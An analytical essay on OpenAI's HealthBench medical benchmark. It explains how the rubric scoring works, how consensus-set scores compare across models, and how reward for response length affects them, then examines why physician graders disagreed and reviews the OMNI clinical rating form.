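Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. A criterion is one statement about a reply, such as "asks how long the pain has lasted", which the grader marks as met or not met. Language models produced some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make a model fail. OpenAI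 selected the conversations for difficulty. The users in them include lay people and health professionals.

The tested system writes only the next reply in each conversation. It can earn points for asking a sensible question, which Med-PaLM's raters had no clear way to reward, but it never receives an answer.

### From an answer to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for things a reply should do and negative points for things it should avoid. The grading model reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time. Its marks match physicians' marks about as often as physicians' marks match one another.

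Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the notes to the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, sets out the arithmetic:

score for one conversation = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points available

The benchmark score is the mean over all conversations, with a mean below 0 raised to 0 and one above 1 lowered to 1.

Suppose the parent of a six-week-old baby with a fever asks whether to wait until morning, and the list has three criteria:

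| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to emergency care now | +10 |
| Explains why fever is more dangerous at this age | +5 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 |

There are 15 positive points available, so four possible replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the baby to emergency care and explains why | (10 + 5) / 15 | 1.00 |
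| Does the same but also recommends ibuprofen | (10 + 5 − 8) / 15 | 0.47 |
| Explains the danger but suggests calling a doctor tomorrow | 5 / 15 | 0.33 |
| Recommends ibuprofen and waiting | −8 / 15 | −0.53 |

The −8 does not enter the denominator. A reply loses points for making the mistake but earns none for avoiding it. A conversation can therefore score below zero, and its negative score enters the mean unchanged. The mean of these four scores is 0.32. Raising negative scores to zero first would make it 0.45.

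A reply can also make up for an omission with points earned elsewhere. If the list had another 25 points' worth of useful details, a reply could leave out the emergency advice, include everything else and score 30 / 40, or 0.75. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with physician-written criteria, contrasts this "compensatory" scoring with its own, in which a reply has to reach a threshold. HealthBench lets physicians give the emergency advice more points than any other item in its conversation. But every conversation counts equally in the final mean, so a missed emergency lowers that mean no more than an equally low-scoring reply about a sore knee.

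The lists seem to reward thoroughness heavily. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored only 0.13, probably because they wrote short replies, as the Med-PaLM physicians did, and so missed many of the points for completeness. The low score is unlikely to reflect a lack of medical knowledge, since physicians also wrote the criteria.

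### Agreeing that a criterion applies

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation and depend on the judgement of whoever wrote them. The 34 consensus criteria, which have only 30 different wordings, are general enough to use in many conversations. A consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if most of the physicians who reviewed that conversation agreed that it was appropriate there.

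*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the physicians sorted the emergency conversations by majority view into three categories: emergencies, non-emergencies and cases that might be emergencies depending on facts the user had not given. The category determines what a good reply should do. In a conditional case, for example, the reply can explain which circumstances would make it an emergency or ask for the missing facts.

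Of the 482 emergency-referral conversations, 139 had a majority for emergency, 180 for conditional and 134 for non-emergency. The other 29 had no clear majority. You et al. had five language models sort the 453 conversations with a clear majority. No model put more than six of the 134 non-emergencies in the emergency category, but the models recognised only 62% to 86% of the conditional cases.

Other consensus criteria cover whether a reply asks for missing context and whether it hedges enough to sound no more certain than the evidence allows. Some cover whether it adapts advice to what is available in the user's country, or whether its language suits the user, who may be a lay person or a professional.

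The majority vote determined only whether a criterion belonged on the list, so physicians who agree that it applies can still disagree about whether a reply meets it. For example, three doctors might all think that a reply should ask about the patient's medicines. If it says "tell me a bit more about your health", one may count that as asking and the other two may not.

Physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met a consensus criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians marked the same reply against the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. The rate was 30.0% for criteria about seeking context, 25.8% for emergency referral and 19.2% for hedging. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of about 78% therefore corresponds to a kappa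 a little under 0.4.

The physicians had agreed on the criteria, but in more than a fifth of cases they disagreed on whether a response met them. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *RubricsTree* (2026), a paper on evaluating personal health assistants, that the consensus criteria are "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters". The paper recommends them as a reward signal for training models for that reason.

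### What the selection does to scores

OpenAI also reports scores on a smaller version of the benchmark, HealthBench Consensus. It keeps 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations, and only the consensus criteria count. A further version, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 difficult conversations. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, it gave scores for seven models on all three:

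| Model | Full set | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini | 37.8 | 4.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4o trails o3 by 28 points on the full set but by only four on the consensus set. One explanation is that selecting for consensus removed the contested material on which models differ. This would resemble the unanimity rule, which raises a system's score by dropping cases that divide clinicians. The 29 emergency conversations without a majority category are a small example of such cases.

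But this can't be the whole explanation. The physicians voted on whether criteria applied, so replies that divided them stayed in the set. The selection also removed a huge number of criteria that physicians had never voted on, many of which may be uncontroversial. A criterion that has to suit a hundred conversations also tends to require something general, such as a referral, which is easier to provide than a specific fact about a drug.

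In relative terms, o3's lead over GPT-4o is almost as large on the consensus set as on the full set. o3 lost 41% fewer points than GPT-4o on the full set (40.2 against 68.0) and 36% fewer on the consensus set (7.2 against 11.3). The gap on the consensus set is only about four points because both models score close to the maximum there.

The other explanation is that the consensus set measures a safety floor, the basic things that any acceptable reply should do. If it were just an easier version of the full set, it should rank the models in roughly the same order. The Hard set ranks all seven models exactly as the full set does, but the rank correlation between the full and consensus sets is only 0.5. The smaller gpt-oss model beats GPT-4o by more than ten points on the full set but trails it by six on the consensus set. It seems to have included more of the details that physicians wanted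 while missing more of the basics. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but a reversal that large still suggests that the two sets measure different things.

Better evidence for the safety floor comes from narrower parts of the consensus set. For the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI reported error rates on high-stakes situations and on adjusting advice to the user's country:

| Model | Errors in urgent situations | Errors on global health context |
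|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.7% |
| o1 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| o3 | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.4% | 0.0% |

o1 and o3 score just over a point apart on the consensus set as a whole, but o1 made more than five times as many errors as o3 in urgent situations. A hospital choosing between them would learn far more from the urgent cases than from the average. So the consensus criteria seem to capture something like a minimum standard of safety, but the overall score is a poor check on it because it mixes emergencies with questions of tone and detail.

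The choice of grader can also matter more than the choice of model. Inspect Evals re-ran the consensus set on 250 conversations with a cheaper grading model. The error rate was 20.1% for o1, compared with a published 8%, and 21.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with a published 12%. These shifts are about as large as the ten-point gap between the best and worst models in the gpt-oss table, so scores from different graders should not go in the same ranking.

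### Later scores and a successor

Scores on the consensus set have stopped rising. In 2025, OpenAI reported 95.7 for gpt-5-thinking and 96.5 for a smaller version of the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 95.4 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also scored lower than gpt-5-thinking on the full set, at 56.9 compared with 67.2.

OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become ten points worse at medicine in a year. Astra's replies were fairly short, averaging 1,760 characters, and OpenAI accepts that longer replies have more chances to satisfy positive criteria. It now publishes length-adjusted scores alongside the raw ones. For each 500 characters beyond 2,000, it subtracts 2.99 points on the full set, 3.92 on the Hard set and 0.20 on the consensus set, and shorter replies gain points at the same rates. At the full-set rate, length alone would account for the gap if gpt-5-thinking's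 replies were about 1,700 characters longer than Astra's. A change in how OpenAI ran the test could also have contributed.

Scores on the full set are about 15 times as sensitive to response length as scores on the consensus set. A reward for longer responses may therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 that disappears when only consensus criteria count.

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where differences in score reflect the grading more than the replies. It recommends a successor, HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, which tests help for clinicians rather than the public. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a system built for the new test, describes how OpenAI reduced 15,079 physician-written conversations to 525 cases covering consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of the cases came from physicians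 who were trying to make a model fail, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). As in the original, each case has its own physician-written criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the test in a larger collection, reports its length-adjusted score as the standard one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors, and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, much closer to the models than on the original benchmark. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 64.7, so the new test still distinguishes between models that the consensus set does not separate.

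*MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when the company that issues a benchmark also sells one of the models tested. For HealthBench, the physicians' role matters as much as the company's. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 example replies and whose feedback shapes how ChatGPT answers. This is probably much the same group that helped to build HealthBench. If so, OpenAI's models have been shaped by feedback from the people who wrote the test, and other companies' models have not. This weakens comparisons between companies, though it isn't cheating and the physicians' preferences may be sound.

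### Physicians' opinions or clinical guidelines

The most basic objection to HealthBench is that its criteria rest on physicians' opinions, which evidence-based medicine ranks below clinical trials and systematic reviews. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on these opinions risks turning regional habits and individual quirks into a standard. They see the greatest danger in poorer countries, because the benchmark has few cases on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may not match local guidelines. They also warn that a model rewarded during training for meeting the criteria will learn the physicians' biases along with their knowledge.

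One proposal is to tie HealthBench's criteria to clinical practice guidelines and record which guideline version each criterion came from. Criteria would count for more if their evidence is stronger under GRADE, a common system for rating how certain medical evidence is. A rule would allow exceptions to the guideline in settings where it doesn't fit, and data on patients' later outcomes would eventually feed back into the scores.

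There is a strong case for recording which guideline version each criterion depends on, because anyone could then find and correct the affected criteria when a guideline changes. HealthBench criteria have no such link. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark that generates its criteria from guidelines, makes the same criticism. A doctor who disagrees with a HealthBench criterion can't look up why it was included or why it is worth seven points rather than four.

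However, guidelines could not fully replace physicians. They can specify which antibiotic to give, but they rarely cover whether to answer a vague message or ask a question first, or how much detail a worried parent can take in. More than a quarter of HealthBench's criteria concern context, communication or following instructions. Many of the consensus criteria do too, and for these, informed opinion may be the best standard available. A guideline also would not settle whether a particular reply meets a criterion, and physicians split on that question in 22.5% of cases.

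Guidelines also contain opinion, because the expert committees that write them have to use their judgement where trials are missing or conflict. Committees in different countries reach different conclusions, so somebody has to choose which guideline applies to a user who hasn't said where they live. The proposed override also depends on opinion, because deciding that a guideline does not fit a clinic without a laboratory is a clinical judgement.

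*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a benchmark whose criteria draw on about 40,000 documents. Each medical claim links to a record with the document's version, the exact passage, the patients it covers and the region, which makes the scoring much easier to check. But the criteria still rely partly on expert opinion, since the second of the three tiers of evidence consists of professional consensus statements and the third includes textbooks. The paper also notes that the tiers are not a validated grading system.

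Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, consider guidelines inadequate too, describing them as coarse summaries that often hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They want developers to train and test models on records of what happened to real patients after treatment. They argue that when the reference standard is human opinion, it is hard to recognise a model that does better than the experts. Outcome data could reveal such an advantage for treatments, where hospitals record both the drug and the result. These data would be much harder to collect for a chatbot's reply to a parent, since nobody usually records what the parent did next.

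## Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

Physicians who marked the same HealthBench reply against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Some physicians may be stricter than others, or some criteria may be vaguer. Medicine may have no settled answer to the user's question, or the user may have left out something important. A physician may also mark differently when tired. The remedy depends on the reason. Retraining physicians won't help if the criteria are at fault, nor will rewriting the criteria if the same physician would mark differently the next day.

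Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagreed in HealthBench, using 60,896 marks that 186 physicians had given for OpenAI. Each mark records whether one physician thought a reply met one of the 34 consensus criteria. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, reply and criterion.

### Dividing up the variation

The analysis began with a mixed model, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. A mark is 1 if the physician thought the reply met the criterion and 0 if not. The model starts from the average mark, about 0.76, and adds an adjustment for each physician and each criterion. Suppose a physician passes replies 5 percentage points more often than average, and replies meet a certain criterion 20 points less often than average. The model then predicts 0.76 + 0.05 − 0.20, or 0.61. If the physician passes the reply, the mark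 is 1, and the remaining 0.39 is the residual, which neither adjustment accounts for.

The physicians were about equally strict. Differences between them accounted for 2.4% of the variance in marks and differences between criteria for 15.8%; the remaining 81.8% was residual. A typical physician's pass rate was within about 7 points of the average, and a typical criterion's was within about 17. Borgohain and Mariathas also identified seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, but removing those physicians' marks lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

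The residual is harder to interpret because Borgohain and Mariathas's model does not adjust for the case itself. They treat the residual as noise in the physicians' judgement of particular cases, but it can be large even when physicians agree. If two physicians both pass an excellent reply, and both fail a careless reply to another conversation on the same criterion, the difference between the two replies still goes into the residual.

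The disagreement rate shows roughly how much of the residual is real disagreement. For yes-or-no marks, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. Pairs disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.18. The full breakdown is then approximately:

| Source of variation in the marks | Share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are harder to meet than others | 15.8% |
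| Some replies do better than others on the same criterion | 23% |
| Some physicians are stricter overall | 2.4% |
| Physicians judge the particular case differently | 59% |

An evaluation is supposed to measure the variation in the first two rows. Together they make up about 39% of the total, consistent with the kappa of just under 0.4 for the same marks. Disagreement about particular cases is still the largest part, but its share is closer to three-fifths than to the four-fifths that the residual would imply.

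### Why the criterion hardly predicts a split

Borgohain and Mariathas then modelled disagreement itself. The criterion accounted for between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the measure, compared with 15.8% of the variation in whether a reply passed.

If most replies advise seeing a doctor but few ask about other medicines, knowing the criterion helps a lot in guessing whether a reply passed. It helps less in guessing whether two physicians disagreed, because that depends more on how borderline the reply was, and any criterion can have borderline replies. When Borgohain and Mariathas grouped the criteria into seven themes, the disagreement rate varied only from 19.2% to 30.0%.

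The range from 19.2% to 30.0% is still large enough to matter, since the higher rate is more than one and a half times the lower. When an outcome is yes or no, even a difference this large can explain a very small percentage of the variance. If physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases in one half of the data and 30.0% in the other, knowing which half a case belonged to would explain less than 2% of the variance in disagreement. Most of the uncertainty would remain because physicians usually agree even in the half with more disagreement.

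### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, names several kinds of disagreement and defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same thing. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that an organisation can measure noise by giving many professionals the same case and seeing how much their answers vary. The method is well suited to HealthBench because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

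Level noise comes from differences in people's average judgements, as when one physician passes more replies than another. Pattern noise comes from differences in how people react to particular cases, even if they are equally strict on average. Some pattern noise is stable. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who once missed a diagnosis in a farmer and now always sends farmers with chest pain for a scan of the heart's arteries. The rest of pattern noise, called occasion noise, has temporary causes. The same doctor, running late at the end of a clinic, might tell another patient with chest pain that it is just a muscle strain.

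*Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper on radiotherapy, gives the relationship between the main kinds:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The squared terms are variances, so they can be taken from the breakdown above. Level noise makes up 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench marks, and pattern noise, including occasion noise, makes up about 59%. Borgohain and Mariathas assign the whole 81.8% residual to pattern noise, which is too much because some of the residual reflects real differences between replies. Even at 59%, pattern noise has about 24 times the variance of level noise.

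Training physicians to be equally strict would therefore help very little, but averaging marks from more physicians would help a good deal. If one physician's mark has a reliability of 0.39, averaging the marks of about 14 physicians would raise it to 0.90. Averaging doesn't remove a lasting difference of opinion, though. If 40% of physicians think a reply should always mention side effects, a larger panel will give a more precise estimate of that share, but the physicians will still disagree.

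### Specialty, labels and text

Borgohain and Mariathas found little in a case that predicted a split between physicians. A language model sorted the conversations by medical specialty, and among the larger groups the split rate ranged from about 21% in family medicine to 25% in ophthalmology. Vascular surgery reached 32%, but with only 44 cases. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties was significant after correction for multiple testing.

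Physicians were also no more or less likely to disagree when they marked conversations in their own specialty. But the physicians were anonymous, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each one's specialty from the subjects of the conversations they had marked. They accept that the guesses were poor enough that they could have hidden a real effect of expertise.

Adding all of HealthBench's own labels, such as the theme of a conversation, changed the residual variance by only 0.12%, while the criterion's share of the total variance fell from 15.8% to 10.5%. The labels probably could not have explained much of the residual, because they seem to be tied to the criteria. Some criteria with identical wording count as separate ones, presumably because they apply to different kinds of conversation. A label shared by every case under a criterion can help explain differences between criteria, but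 not differences between cases under the same criterion.

Physicians disagreed more on criteria that called for more of a value judgement, but the effect was small. The degree of value judgement, the length of the criterion and the length of the reply together accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict from the text which cases would split physicians. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen split case above a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Predictions from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, had an AUC of 0.485. A simpler method, based mainly on word counts and the wording of the criterion, reached 0.58. By comparison, other researchers had reached 0.78 when predicting disagreement between experts over diabetic eye disease.

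The failure of embeddings to predict disagreement is only limited evidence that it can't be predicted from the text. An embedding of a whole conversation mostly captures its subject and general content, but physicians may disagree because of one sentence near the end of the reply, such as a vague request for more details. Borgohain and Mariathas used only general-purpose embeddings and suggest that medical ones might pick up finer distinctions. For now, a benchmark's organisers can't use these methods to find the contentious cases in advance and send only those to extra raters.

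### Borderline replies

Physicians disagreed most about replies of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of physicians' marks that were passes. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of marks were passes, and on 38.5% where fewer than half were. The fitted curve for disagreement rises and then falls, which Borgohain and Mariathas take as confirmation that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies. The evidence is better for the good replies, because the group with fewer than half passes includes both bad and borderline ones.

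Some of this pattern is arithmetic. If two physicians mark each case and 95% of all marks are passes, they can split on at most 10% of cases, because every split requires a fail. If half of all marks are passes, they could split on every case. When Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality without using the case they were trying to predict, the share of variation in disagreement that it accounted for fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. Borderline replies still seem to divide physicians more, but this explains little, since a reply is borderline partly because physicians disagree about it.

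### Missing information and medical ambiguity

The most useful finding came from labels that physicians had given the conversations in a separate exercise. They had decided whether a conversation involved uncertainty that more information could reduce, uncertainty that came only from medicine itself, or no uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases:

| Type of conversation | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
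|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a split are the number of splits divided by the number of agreements. The odds were 0.39 (28 to 72) with missing information and 0.15 where there was no uncertainty, a ratio of about 2.55.

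Missing information could divide physicians even when they agree about the drugs involved, because they may imagine different patients. Suppose someone writes that their mother's tablets make her dizzy and asks if she should stop taking them, without naming the tablets. A physician who assumes they are sleeping pills may accept a reply that suggests skipping tonight's dose and calling her doctor. Another who assumes the drug is dangerous to stop suddenly may fail the same reply.

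The labels accounted for only 3.4% of the variation in splits, and Borgohain and Mariathas take this as a sign that supplying the missing facts would leave most disagreement in place. But the raw rates suggest a larger benefit. If the cases with missing information had split at the 13.2% rate, there would have been about 500 fewer splits out of roughly 1,640, a reduction of almost a third. If the missing information caused the extra splits, that reduction is a better guide for test designers to the possible gain than the percentage of variance.

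That isn't certain, because different types of conversation probably had different criteria. In the emergency conversations that You and colleagues studied, for instance, the criterion varied with whether the urgency was clear or depended on missing facts. If conversations with missing information more often had a criterion about asking questions, physicians may have split more because it was hard to judge whether a reply had asked well enough. Criteria about seeking context did have the highest split rate of any theme. The odds ratio of 2.55 comes directly from the raw rates, so it doesn't correct for differences in criteria.

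The three groups also have a combined split rate of 19.2%, the same as the hedging theme, so the comparison seems to cover only conversations about responding under uncertainty rather than HealthBench as a whole. A separate set of 3,230 cases had labels for whether the user had given enough context. Physicians split on 35.3% of the cases without enough context and 25.8% of those with enough, an odds ratio of 1.56. This supports the main finding, but even with enough context, physicians disagreed more often than the overall rate of 22.5%.

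The result for medical ambiguity should also be read narrowly. Physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, not which treatment was right. In an ambiguous case, the criterion might be that the reply admits the uncertainty, and two physicians who would treat the patient differently can easily agree on whether it does. The interval around the odds ratio also ranges from 18% lower odds of disagreement to 25% higher.

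Ambiguity does matter when physicians answer the medical question themselves. *AcuityBench* (2026) sorts medical cases into four levels of urgency and includes 369 HealthBench conversations. Physicians disagreed substantially about the urgency of 61 of these, and another 58 fell on the boundary between two levels. The HealthBench marks therefore don't show that doctors rarely disagree about medicine.

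### Is the limit on agreement structural?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", and that better criteria or automatic sorting of cases won't raise agreement on their own. Their main reason is that everything they could measure left about 97% of the variation in physician disagreement unexplained. But the unexplained variation may still have removable causes, and some of their measures were too crude to detect them.

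The analysis could detect that physicians disagreed more often on one consensus criterion than another, but not that they disagreed too often on all 34. The criteria are worded generally, so each physician has to decide what "enough" hedging or context means in each case. If all 34 were equally vague, differences between criteria would explain none of the variation in disagreement, but rewriting them all could still prevent many disagreements. The physicians' marks don't cover any of the thousands of criteria written for single conversations, so they can't show whether more specific wording would help.

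Flawed wording in the criteria may have caused some of the disagreement. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models look for defects in the criteria of HealthBench Professional, the newer test for clinicians. A majority of the models judged 16.4% of the criteria too subjective, and 11.3% to combine several requirements that should be separate. This is weak evidence about the physicians' marks in HealthBench, because it concerns different criteria, the models agreed poorly on which ones were defective, and no physicians checked the results.

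Another problem is that only two physicians marked the reply in 94.1% of cases, so any split in those cases was one against one. The overall disagreement rate of 22% could arise if physicians in general were divided 87% to 13% on every case. It could also arise if they were divided exactly in half on 44% of cases and all agreed on the rest. In the first situation, a larger panel would nearly always find the majority view. In the second, almost half the cases would have no majority view to find. Two marks per case aren't enough to distinguish between these situations, and "structural" describes the second much better than the first.

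Clinicians have agreed more closely in some other evaluations. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether models had answered clinical questions correctly, and their mean kappa was 0.61. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians used a structured rubric to rate how chatbots dealt with suicide risk, with check-ins between batches, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. Their most common disagreement was still between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". These figures suggest that, on at least some tasks, clinicians grading chatbots can agree much more closely than they did in HealthBench. They don't show that the HealthBench physicians could have agreed as closely, because the tasks were different and these coefficients depend on the mix of good and bad answers.

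Borgohain and Mariathas have good evidence that the disagreement did not come mainly from a few harsh physicians or a few bad criteria, so removing either would barely change it. It is still unclear whether the disagreement would persist with clearer criteria and fuller conversations.

### Experiments that could settle it

No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Borgohain and Mariathas give the highest priority to having the same physicians mark the same cases again later, which nobody did for HealthBench. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time. If a physician's second mark differed from the first in 4% of cases, occasion noise would account for about 4/22, or 18%, of the disagreement between physicians, and stable differences of opinion for most of the rest. If it differed in 18% of cases, occasion noise would account for about 82%, and there would be little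 point in looking for deeper causes.

Existing studies don't show which is more likely. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could be 20% to 40% of the residual, partly because pathologists often contradict their own earlier diagnoses of borderline biopsies. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases at different times. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the opinions changed. The closest match to HealthBench is *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, in which two reviewers graded chatbots' answers about nerve pain from the lower back. Kappa was 0.70 to 1.0 between each reviewer's earlier and later grades, and 0.54 to 0.85 between the two reviewers. This suggests some stable differences, but the estimates are very rough because there were only nine questions.

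To test whether missing information causes physicians to disagree, researchers could write two versions of a conversation, one with the missing fact and one without, and have physicians mark the same reply to both. Repeat marking would not show whether the missing fact was the cause. The criterion, such as whether the advice is safe, would have to make sense in both versions. A criterion about asking for the missing fact would not apply once the user had supplied it. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest the simpler step of having physicians flag the particular replies and criteria for which they lack information, instead of labelling whole conversations.

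Existing ratings may be enough to test whether more specific criteria reduce disagreement. For *ClinConsensus*, two separate groups of physicians judged the same replies using criteria written for each case, with up to 82,500 met-or-not-met decisions. If they disagreed much less often than the HealthBench physicians, the general wording of HealthBench's criteria would be a likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect because 80 of the 90 physicians in the first group were still in specialist training, while none of the 45 in the second group were.

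## The OMNI rating form and why reported agreement varies so much

Clearer criteria might have reduced the disagreement in HealthBench. One way to provide them is a shared form with written guidance for each grade. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) built one for judging AI output across health care in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. In the pilot, two raters chose the same grade for the same output only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the task. Yet several smaller studies from the same year report almost perfect agreement between clinicians grading chatbots. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in what the clinicians graded, how they prepared and which statistic the researchers reported.

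### How the form was built

Cornelisse and colleagues began with 69 publications, most of them about how people evaluate AI in health care. Their first draft of the form followed HealthBench closely and had raters score six broad qualities on a sliding scale from −10 to +10. A panel of 23 experts, including doctors, pharmacists, psychologists and AI researchers, then revised it by email over three rounds. The panel separated safety from completeness, which had shared a score, and replaced the sliding scale with four grades from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". There is no neutral grade, so raters must agree or disagree unless they choose "not applicable".

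| Domain | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right and match current clinical standards |
| Safety | Whether the output avoids harm and sends people for help when needed |
| Recognizes Uncertainty | Whether it admits gaps in the evidence or in what the user has said |
| Completeness | Whether it covers every important part of the request |
| Communicates Clearly | Whether structure and vocabulary suit the reader |
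| Empathetic | Whether it responds to the user's feelings with respect |
| Context Aware | Whether it fits the user's role, location and circumstances |
| Referencing | Whether good, traceable sources support the key points |
| Follows Instructions | Whether it does what the user asked, within safe limits |
| Avoids Coerciveness | Whether it is free of flattery, promotion and manipulation |

The panel's consensus was weaker than it sounds, because all 23 experts were investigators on the study and the process ended once nobody objected. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can count silence or deference as agreement.

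Before grading an output, the rater imagines the answer an expert would have given. The rater then starts at "strongly disagree" and moves up a grade only if the output has none of the faults that rule out the higher grade. The most serious fault decides the grade, and unlike in HealthBench, good details elsewhere can't make up for it. This is sensible for safety but probably lowers agreement, because two raters' grades may be far apart if only one of them notices a dangerous dose.

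### The pilot

Cornelisse and colleagues tried the form on four tasks:

| Task | Outputs | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Answering health questions from Reddit, an online forum | 150 (100 by AI, 50 by physicians) | 4 doctors |
| Making health images and videos | 40 | 4 pharmacists |
| Answering pharmacists' continuing-education questions | 40 | 3 pharmacists |
| Writing letters from oncologists to family doctors | 20 | 4 oncologists |

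In each task, every rater graded every output on all ten domains, which gave 9,600 ratings in total. Cornelisse and colleagues count 15 raters, but their list of initials suggests that two pharmacists each took part in two tasks, which would make 13 people.

Raters judged Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the Reddit questions favourably more than 90% of the time in nine of the ten domains. The physicians' forum replies received at least 45% unfavourable ratings in nine domains, but these were informal posts, and Cornelisse and colleagues did not treat them as a measure of what physicians can do. Images and videos had the worst ratings of the AI outputs, with more than 30% unfavourable in nine domains for both OpenAI's and Google's systems.

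Cornelisse and colleagues compared systems by pooling the ratings and using chi-square tests, which assume that every rating is independent. Four people's ratings of the same answer are not independent, so the tests probably make the differences between systems look more certain than they are. The researchers describe these comparisons only as a source of hypotheses.

Exact agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 30.8% to 53.4% across the four tasks, with "not applicable" counted as a fifth option. Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses and here excludes "not applicable", ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

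Agreement also varied between domains, but the article leaves those figures to a supplement. Its clearest sign of trouble is how often raters chose "not applicable". For Referencing, they chose it in more than 30% of ratings on the Reddit answers and on the images and videos, and in more than half on the letters. The rate also passed 50% for Avoids Coerciveness on the letters, and 30% for Recognizes Uncertainty and Empathetic on the images and videos. These rates don't prove that raters disagreed, since they may all have chosen "not applicable" for the same outputs. But they could plausibly differ over whether a letter between two doctors should cite sources, or whether a video can show empathy. Referencing is therefore the domain most likely to have divided them, at least over whether it applied.

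### What merging the grades does

When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the four grades into two, favourable and unfavourable, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They take this as a sign that much of the disagreement was about how strongly raters approved or disapproved, rather than whether they approved.

But merging the grades was bound to increase agreement somewhat, because raters who chose the same grade still match and some who chose different grades now match too. Suppose two raters don't read the outputs and each assigns grades at random, choosing "strongly agree" 40% of the time, "agree" 40%, "disagree" 10% and "strongly disagree" 10%. They would choose the same grade 34% of the time (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01). After merging, each would be favourable 80% of the time and unfavourable 20%, so they would match 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), twice as often as before.

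AC2, like AC1, tends to be high when most grades are favourable. The two random raters would have an AC2 of about 0.46, not far below the pilot's lowest figure of 0.49, so how good 0.49 is depends on how the grades were spread in that task.

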